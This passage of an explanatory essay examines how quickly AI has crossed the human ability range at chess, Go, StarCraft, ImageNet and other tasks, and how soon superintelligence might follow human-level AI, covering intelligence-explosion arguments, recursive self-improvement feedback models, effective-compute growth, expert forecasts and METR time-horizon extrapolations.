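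Bostrom took up the idea in a passage reproduced on the quotations site organism.earth. He grants that the gap between a dumb and a clever person may look large to us, but thinks that on a less parochial view the two "have nearly indistinguishable minds".

Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's. To predict that AI will cross the human range quickly, one must also assume that anyone who can build one mind will soon be able to build another of similar design. The blogger Scott Alexander spells out this prediction in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

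In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky agreed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He did not withdraw his claim about how much room there is above human ability.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will move quickly from the bottom of the human range to the top. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have faults such as a broken fuel tank, and an afternoon's repair could make one of them fast. A home-made car that has only just matched the slowest rocket car might need two centuries of engineering to match the fastest.

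In the same way, the cleverest people's brains may have the same design as everyone else's but work better. A small fault can do a lot of damage, so two nearly identical brains can perform very differently. We also can't tell from their similarity how much engineering it would take to get from one level of performance to the other, because both brains already contain nearly all of the design work. Grace's extreme case is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the ability of a dead brain long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living people.

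Grace has a genetic reason to expect large differences between people. Harmful new mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people always carry some. If these mutations affect thinking, people will vary in ability whether it is easy or hard to improve on the human brain. AI developers can therefore learn little from this variation about how hard their work will be. Grace allows that they could learn something if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

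AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence that people's performance differs widely. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and at least one scored 100. The fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their legs have the same design.

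These comparisons don't isolate intelligence, since training and motivation also affect who wins a contest or publishes a lot. Grace's argument is strongest as an objection to Yudkowsky's inference. It doesn't establish how quickly AI crosses the human range, which can only be measured from records of AI performance.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile them

Alexander found both sides persuasive. Yudkowsky's picture seemed like common sense to him, but Grace's records showed that computers took decades to get from mediocre to excellent. He tried several explanations and found a problem with each.

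He began with Grace's own explanation, harmful mutations. Mutations account for differences among people, but he thought they didn't solve the main puzzle, because a mouse still seems much further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein.

Perhaps, then, the brain is badly suited to the tasks people use for comparison. Alexander imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. To get a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a few operations per second however fast the computer is. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with the best players getting access to more of the brain's real power. A bad player would then be close to the worst possible player, and the human range in chess would be very wide. But the range also looked wide in driving, which relies on seeing and moving,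 and brains evolved to do both. When Alexander wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considered that a program may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls within the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had quick reflexes but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. He still found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers suggested that people only compare humans with computers at tasks where the two are close. That would rule out compiling spreadsheets, where computers are far ahead, as well as charming voters, which computers could not do at the time.

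His last suggestion was that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. On an invented scale, he gave mice 10 points, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project started at zero and reached the chimpanzee's level after five years, it would be gaining 4 points a year. At that rate, it would reach the village idiot after

$$\frac{50}{4}=12.5\ \text{years}$$

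and Einstein after 50, having spent three-quarters of the time inside the human range. AI would therefore cross the range slowly, just as Grace's records suggest.

Alexander worried that if the difference is that large, intelligence may be easy to increase once a basic design works, since evolution produced humans from ape-like ancestors quite quickly. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made bigger by adding more hydrogen. But he noted that AI had not followed this pattern so far, since improving chess programs and self-driving cars had taken a lot of work.

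### The records

AI Impacts has estimated when machines entered and left the human range at several tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: rating of about 800, beginner level | 2006: rating of 2,902, above any human's | about 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956: probably beats beginners | 1994: level with the world champion | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987: better than beginners | 2017: beats the top-ranked player | over 30 years |
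| StarCraft | 1998: beats new players | 2018: beats a strong professional | about 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: just below eye specialists | 2016: level with eye specialists | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2012: better than untrained people | 2015: better than one trained person | 3 years |

In chess, machines seem to have spent almost no time below the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a 1957 program, apparently the first that could play a complete game, which already played at about beginner level. The program's rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose source AI Impacts could not find. This history is the reverse of Yudkowsky's line, on which a machine should climb a long way to the village idiot and then take a short step to Einstein.

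The start of the draughts record is even less certain. In 1956 the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel showed his program on television. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats the demonstration as weak evidence of beginner level. It estimates that the crossing took more than 33 years, even if the program reached beginner level after 1956. At the top of the range, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 and won the match when he withdrew because of illness. Chinook won none of the games they finished in that match, so it is fairer to call it level with Tinsley than superhuman.

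*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, because they rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. Machines had passed beginners by 1987 but may have done so much earlier, so the table gives only a minimum for the time AI took to cross the human range. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. A new version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

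StarCraft is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs to estimate when AI entered the human range. The start and end of the crossing also come from different games, since the early programs played the original StarCraft and Google DeepMind's AlphaStar played its sequel. AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit.

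Many observers thought AlphaStar had won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019). Google DeepMind later limited it to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. With these limits, it still outperformed 99.8 per cent of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, but some people remained better.

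### Two tasks that aren't games

ImageNet is a large collection of pictures sorted into categories. In the contest based on it, a program names five of 1,000 possible categories for each picture and succeeds if the right one is among them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates a beginner's level from five people who tried the task. They got between 11 and 26 per cent wrong, with a median of 19 per cent. A program called AlexNet got 15.3 per cent wrong in 2012. The upper end of the human range is the score of one person, who got 5.1 per cent wrong after practising on a few hundred pictures. A Microsoft program got 4.5 per cent wrong in 2015.

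AI Impacts uses that 5.1 per cent error rate as the level of a trained person, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts' work, treats it as average human performance. This project puts beginner level at about twice that error rate, which programs reached in 2013, and superhuman level at half of it, which they reached in 2017. By these definitions, programs took four years to go from beginner to superhuman level in the same contest.

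The choice of end point matters more in poker. The same project rates Loki, a 1997 program, as above average at limit Texas hold 'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes. Polaris, developed in 2007, beat a team of six professionals. Cepheus, which was practically unbeatable, came 18 years after Loki. AI therefore took about ten years to cross the upper part of the range if the end point is beating professionals, and 18 if it is near-perfect play.

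Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from pictures of the back of the eye. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compares programs with specialists on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they detect, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly clear.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
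| Average eye specialist | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The first program caught more disease than the specialists, but it wrongly flagged about one healthy case in six, compared with their one in twenty. Johnson says it took about ten years to get from just below expert level to slightly above it, though her dates, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. Either figure covers only the last part of the range. A medical student would presumably do much worse than the 1996 program, so a crossing measured from beginner level would have started earlier.

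### The chess figures

Chess has the best data because players and programs have numerical ratings. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014. If programs rose from 800 to that level in 49 years, their average gain was

$$\frac{2882-800}{49}\approx 42\ \text{points a year}$$

The last 450 points of the human range separate the best player in history from someone at about 2,430, who would be roughly among the world's top 10,000. Under the rating formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 93 per cent against that player. At the average rate, a program would need

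$$\frac{450}{42}\approx 10.7\ \text{years}$$

to close the gap. In practice this stretch seems to have gone somewhat faster, taking seven or eight years on a rough reading of the record. Even so, chess programs spent a long time being better than almost everyone and worse than the champion.

The record is clearer for the years after programs passed human level. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs using thousands of games between them, put the leading program at 2,902 in 2006, 3,238 in September 2008 and 3,558 in July 2020. The top rating rose 336 points in about two years, but only 320 in the next twelve. Because progress was so uneven, the average rate is a poor guide to any particular period.

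A reader of Slate Star Codex suggested why chess programs improved fairly steadily over the long run. Early programs searched every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and each extra move multiplies the number of sequences, so exponential growth in computer speed produced only a steady increase in depth. If that is right, the 49 years reflect an inefficient method as well as the distance between a beginner and Carlsen.

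Alexander notes that as late as September 2015 no Go program had beaten a professional in a fair game, yet AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March. AI took more than 30 years to cross the whole range of human ability in Go, but it crossed the range among professionals in months after the method changed to AlphaGo's combination of learning and search.

### Why games may mislead

AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere. One reason is the number of people who practise. Hundreds of millions of people have played chess, and some have worked at it all day since childhood, so the top of the human range is very high. Nobody sorts ImageNet pictures for a living. If people did, the best of them might make far fewer errors than the one person who practised, and AI would have needed longer to catch up.

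Researchers also chose games partly because computers could attempt them. A program needs no cameras, hands or knowledge of the world to make a legal chess move, so it can reach the human range almost at once and then take decades to cross it. For image recognition, by contrast, AI Impacts counts more than 14 years of work before machines matched untrained people, which fits Yudkowsky's line much better than chess does.

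AI progressed even more slowly at summarizing text. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the first attempt to 1958, beginner level to 2005 and average human level to 2019. But the early programs selected sentences from the original text, while the later ones wrote new sentences, so these dates cover two different tasks.

### Have crossings become shorter?

Recent test results seem to support this. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored slightly higher than skilled people from other fields. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored people with doctorates in the relevant subject. AI therefore took about a year and a half to cross the range between these two groups. This figure is approximate because the score for people from other fields comes from the full question set, while the score for people with doctorates comes from the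 harder subset. The range also ends at the average expert, not the best one.

In March 2026, leading models could do almost nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 games. By September, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median successful player on nearly every level. AI had gone from the bottom to the middle of the human range in six months, at games that no person or model had practised. The comparison with the median doesn't show how the model compares with the best players.

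Scores rose most dramatically on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6 per cent 14 months later. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

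The two scores come from different sets of problems. The tier launched with 50, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43, after an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some early answers may therefore have been right but marked wrong. This can't explain much of the rise, however. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get credit for, a model that scored 5 per cent overall would have solved only about

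$$\frac{5}{100-42}\approx 9\%$$

of the others.

AI will probably cross the range of human ability faster now than it did in the past. Developers spend far more on AI than anyone spent on chess programs. They also improve one general model instead of writing a new program for each task, so one improvement can raise scores on many tests at once.

But recent crossings would look fast even if nothing had changed. A test that came out in 2023 can't yet show a ten-year crossing. Tasks at which AI is still partway through the human range have no end date, so they are left off the list. When AI Impacts wrote about the human range, for example, robots were still at the slow, clumsy end of it in handling objects. A fair comparison would include these unfinished cases and count the years they have taken so far.

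### Saturating a test

The limits of a test depend on which questions its makers chose, and needn't match the limits of human ability. Suppose a chess test consists only of games against opponents rated 2,000. A program that improved from a rating of 1,500 to 2,650 would raise its score from about 5 per cent to almost 98 per cent. The test would then be saturated, but the program would have covered little more than half of the human range, because it started far above a beginner and would still lose to Carlsen.

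The easiest problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 are probably even harder. Most adults couldn't solve any of the test's problems, so a model that solved 5 per cent of them in 2025 was already ahead of nearly everyone on this test. Without scores from mathematicians who tried the same problems under the same conditions, we can't tell when models passed the typical specialist or the best one.

Tests also leave out much of the task they are named after. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still recognised objects better than models in real use, even though models did well on standard picture sets, including some designed to be hard for machines. One reason it gives is that nobody had measured how difficult the pictures were, so a model could score well on a set with too few difficult ones.

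Eye screening had a similar gap between test results and practice. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on the same 311,604 pictures from 23,724 American veterans. Most did no better than human graders. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent, so the weakest missed about half of the cases.

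## How long after human-level AI would superintelligence come?

Predictions of how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI range from a few days to several decades, and some people think it will never come. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI systems will speed up AI research. AI took decades to get from beginner to champion at chess, but only months to cross much of the human range on some recent tests. To become superintelligent, it would have to outperform the best people in virtually every field, including those where it still does poorly.

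The answer also depends on how we define human-level. If a system counts as human-level only once its weakest skill reaches the human median, the remaining time to superintelligence is shorter than if we go by its average skill.

### The classic arguments

I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He thought the machine that could start it would probably be built in the twentieth century.

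His argument starts with a machine that is already superhuman, so it doesn't cover the gap between human level and that machine. It also assumes that improvements don't get much harder to find. If they do, a machine might design a slightly better successor that can't easily find the next improvement.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they can almost certainly build a more intelligent one "shortly thereafter". He expected the software to take longer than the hardware, so computers would be substantially more powerful than brains by the time anyone built a human-level mind. He thought the world might then change beyond recognition in a month or two, or even a day or two. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or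 after 2030.

He also described how he could be wrong. If single brain cells do much more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware might then stop improving before it matched the brain, because designing it would become too complex for engineers.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split the argument into steps. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Getting from human-level AI to AI+ requires that people built the first system by a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to produce ever cleverer children. Similarly, someone who copied a brain into software might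 not know how to improve it.

To get from AI+ to AI++, more intelligent systems must be proportionately better at designing their successors. Suppose instead that one generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the next improves by 5 per cent, and the gain keeps halving. The process could continue forever, but the total gain would never be much more than 20 per cent.

### Speed, copying and shared memory

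Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than 20 years. A developer that had trained one artificial researcher could run thousands of copies the same day if it had enough computers. Genewein and colleagues point out that each copy would have the original's memories as well as its abilities. The copies could share what they learned afterwards, by exchanging recordings of their experience or the changes training made to their weights. People can pass on most of what they learn only by talking, writing or demonstrating.

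Digital systems can also think faster on faster computers. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone could produce anything deeper. He asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. But people, unlike dogs, build on what earlier generations discovered. Human societies produced calculus, vaccines and computers within the last few centuries without any great change in the human brain, so a fast human-level mind could probably get much further than a fast dog mind.

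Copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes, unlike the members of a varied human team. Human organisations gain a lot from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a group of near-identical language models can gain in the same way, since today's AI groups often benefit mainly from working in parallel. Such groups might be easier to manage, though. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of managers.

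Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast, cooperating AI systems would amount to a superintelligence, even if no single system exceeded human level. The timing depends on how quickly the computing power to run them becomes available.

### Tenfold growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which counts improvements in software as if they were extra hardware. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for the computing that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. An algorithm that is three times as efficient reaches the same performance with a third of the computing. Together, the factors give

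$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

which they round down to 10. Each factor is uncertain, and they note that many published estimates are higher.

If effective compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, it would be 10 billion times larger. For every AI system that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than one for each person alive. But spending on hardware can't keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year for that long. After ten years, it would be more than 9,000 times larger. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so their annual spending would be many times the output of the world economy.

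Genewein and colleagues also consider what would happen if spending stopped growing. They expect the cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, even if the best systems got no better.

However, ability may not grow as fast as computing. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a tenfold increase in computing each year produces one step a year, which is steady progress with no explosion. The most advanced systems may also need far more computing per task, which would limit how many copies anyone could run.

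### Four pathways and seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to ASI. Developers could train larger models with more data and computing power, find a fundamentally better method, or combine many AGIs into groups that achieve more than their members could alone. AI systems could also do the work of improving AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. These pathways can operate together. For instance, a more efficient algorithm lets the same computers run a larger group of AGIs.

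Recursive self-improvement can happen without a program rewriting its own code. AI can help design chips, and it can produce proofs, software and worked solutions for later models to learn from. Groups of systems can also specialise and put the resources they save into growth.

Each pathway could run into trouble. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks, along with forces that might counteract them:

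| Possible bottleneck | What might counteract it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, practice and carefully selected AI output |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Income from AI, more efficient systems, new construction |
| Neural networks can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers |
| Systems can't form new concepts (the abstraction barrier) | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of systems |
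| Nobody can reliably measure general ability above human level | Automatic test-making and AI-assisted review |
| Governments or developers deliberately slow down | Commercial and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of these obstacles is to stop progress. Each obstacle's effect would depend on the pathway. A shortage of money would seriously hinder developers who relied on larger models, but it would matter much less if someone found a method that needed little computing.

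### Harder ideas and slow experiments

The best evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. The economists estimate that keeping this up now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had declined in other fields, including agriculture.

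Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could increase the number of researchers much faster than ideas get harder to find. At tenfold growth a year, 18 times as many artificial researchers would take

$$\log_{10} 18 \approx 1.26\ \text{years}$$

Part of that growth comes from buying more hardware. Better chips and algorithms alone would give a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, and the increase would take nearly two years. Chipmakers needed more than 40 years for the same increase.

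But researchers also have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten months, four for thinking and programming and six for running experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over six months.

AI research needs a lot of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A million new artificial researchers would have to compete for the same chips to think and to test their ideas. They might choose their experiments better than people do, and so need fewer. Biology and manufacturing have stricter limits, because more computing doesn't make cells grow or factories go up any faster. A superintelligence has to outperform people in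 fields like these as well as in programming.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

Whether AI research can accelerate on its own depends on which effect is stronger, the growing difficulty of research or the growing ability of AI to do it. A simple equation combines them. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose that the number of human researchers and computers stays fixed. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{\varphi}, \qquad\text{so the growth rate is}\qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{\varphi-1}$$

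where k depends on the fixed researchers and computers, and φ measures how strongly past progress affects new progress. Harder research lowers φ. More useful AI researchers raise it.

If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and the loop dies away. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the next three are as follows:

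| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With φ at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them fit into 41 months. Nothing can grow infinitely, so φ would have to fall as the loop ran into a limit. Good's argument depends on φ staying above 1 long enough for AI to far surpass people. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, since the loop could still have a φ of 0.5.

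Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, build more detailed versions of this model. They show how a loop could speed up briefly and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before, and the other process would limit any further gains.

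They also think AI might accelerate only in areas where software can easily check the results, such as programming and mathematics. A system might then keep getting better at designing algorithms without improving as quickly at law or management. Such a loop could run for years without producing an ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it.

### Has the loop started to speed up?

To compare their model with current data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition φ > 1 as a product of three quantities:

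$$\text{return to research} \times r \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The number 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Multiplying training computing by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. The unknown is r, the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. The condition holds if

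$$r > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 15\%$$

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The condition would be met only if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI for programmers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

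$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value may be lower still. However, the gain per point has probably been rising, because a small improvement to a capable model helps researchers more than a small improvement to a model that can barely program.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the return to research. One of the estimates they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would then already be strong enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the threefold a year they assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold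 in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what researchers need to measure than for determining whether an acceleration has begun.

More direct evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64 per cent of the time. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. These results are compatible, because writing code faster doesn't speed up experiments by the same factor.

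METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that each 1 per cent gain took people roughly 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. If that rate held throughout, the speedup took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, then tried to improve a highly optimised version but made only small contributions.

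*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. A new agent may produce a burst of improvements as it finds the easy ones, then slow down. Researchers who measured only the burst would overestimate the agent's long-run effect.

Rapid progress doesn't show that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point using a "reproduction number", like the one for infectious diseases. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. Progress can be fast even when the number is below 1, for example because companies are spending more. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, much as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases.

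Two members of the economists' group, writing for METR (2026), say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They discuss several bottlenecks that might end it early but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Forecasts of the gap

Forecasters have used very different start and end points. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked AI researchers and theorists about the gap, and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in 2022. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions.

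| Forecast | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI can do most professions at least as well as a typical human | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Median chance of 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | Median chance of 60% within 30 years |
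| AI Futures Project | AI can do the programming in AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply | AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | Less than a year |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video-game test | "General" AI passes harder tests and can assemble a model car | About 4 years |

The AI Impacts survey's respondents were less confident than Müller and Bostrom's that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. This is surprising because the AI Impacts survey starts from a much higher level, with machines already beating human workers at everything, which might be expected to shorten the gap. Its respondents may have set a higher standard for "vastly better", or the two surveys may have reached people with different views.

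Müller and Bostrom's figure of 75 per cent within 30 years depends on who replied. They contacted 549 people, and 170 answered. Of those, 72 had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, some of which Müller and Bostrom had organised, and the median in this group was 90 per cent. The medians in the other three groups were 50, 55 and 60 per cent, and the lowest came from 29 of the most cited AI researchers. For a jump within two years, the medians in all four groups were between 5 and 15 per cent.

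About half of the respondents to a 2023 AI Impacts survey thought there was at least an even chance that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

*AI 2027* describes a faster scenario, because AI takes over AI research early. AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and a superintelligence around the end of that year. The project has since revised its dates several times, and one scenario doesn't show how likely its authors thought other outcomes were. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent.

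In July 2026, the median dates on Metaculus were August 2028 for its weaker kind of AI and October 2032 for its stronger one. The four-year difference isn't a forecast of superintelligence, because even the stronger AI doesn't have to beat the best people. Subtracting the medians also doesn't give the median gap, especially when different people answered the two questions. The difference does illustrate how much a forecast can change when the definition adds work with robots.

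### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

We can also estimate the gap by extending a trend. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months.

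Suppose that human-level AI can do a task that takes one person a year, and that a much more capable system can do one that takes ten years. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$$

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI, equal to 20,000 experts working for ten years. That is 200,000 work-years, or 17.6 doublings from one work-year. The table also shows how long it would take to get from 16 hours, about the longest horizon METR can measure, to one work-year of 2,000 hours.

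| Doubling time | 16 hours to 1 work-year | 1 to 10 work-years | 1 to 200,000 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | 10 months | 4.3 years |
| 4 months | 28 months | 13 months | 5.9 years |
| 7 months | 49 months | 23 months | 10.3 years |

On any of these trends, going from one work-year to ten would take a system about half as long as going from today's measurable limit to one work-year. But the time from human-level AI to superintelligence could be anywhere from less than a year to more than ten years, depending mostly on how we define superintelligence.

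The last column is the least reliable. A project that takes 20,000 people ten years requires many kinds of expertise and a lot of organisation, so it isn't just a very long task for one person. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where models do unusually well. A model that fails half the time is too unreliable to run a ten-year project. Even at the first finishing line, a system would only match what one person could do in ten years, though it might work much faster.

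The time horizon would double more slowly if spending on computing slowed, and faster if AI began to accelerate AI research. Tasks may also stop getting much harder beyond a certain length. Someone who can manage a one-year project, by keeping notes and correcting mistakes, can often manage a three-year one. If the same is true of AI, its time horizon could jump from months to many years without a large increase in ability.

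METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so every figure in the table is beyond what anyone has measured well. Better measurements will be hard to get because timing people on a one-year task takes a year, and the models' horizon would grow about 17-fold in that time if it doubled every 89 days.

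## Does superhuman ability bring practical power?

A superintelligence would outperform people at nearly every task, but not necessarily by much. Its lead at a task is limited by headroom, which is how much better than the best humans it is possible to be. If the best doctors already chose the right treatment 99 per cent of the time, a superhuman doctor could help only a few more patients. Even where there is plenty of headroom, a system might lack the practical power to use its ability.

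### Easy tasks and impossible ones

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why a task may have little headroom above human performance. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that no intelligence could do it well. For example, a superintelligence that had to bet before a fair 37-number roulette wheel was spun would pick the right number one time in 37 on average, the same as a person.

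Chess has much more headroom. In 2023, Understanding AI gave the rating of the program Stockfish as 3,545 and Magnus Carlsen's as 2,839. Under the usual formula, Carlsen's expected score per game would be

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(3545-2839)/400}}\approx 0.017$$

or fewer than two points from 100 games. This is a rough figure, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents.

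Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that computers' lead over people in chess is still tiny compared with their lead in multiplying large numbers. After long analysis, chess programs mostly choose openings that people have played for decades. According to the essay, a program starting without its queen probably couldn't beat the human champion.

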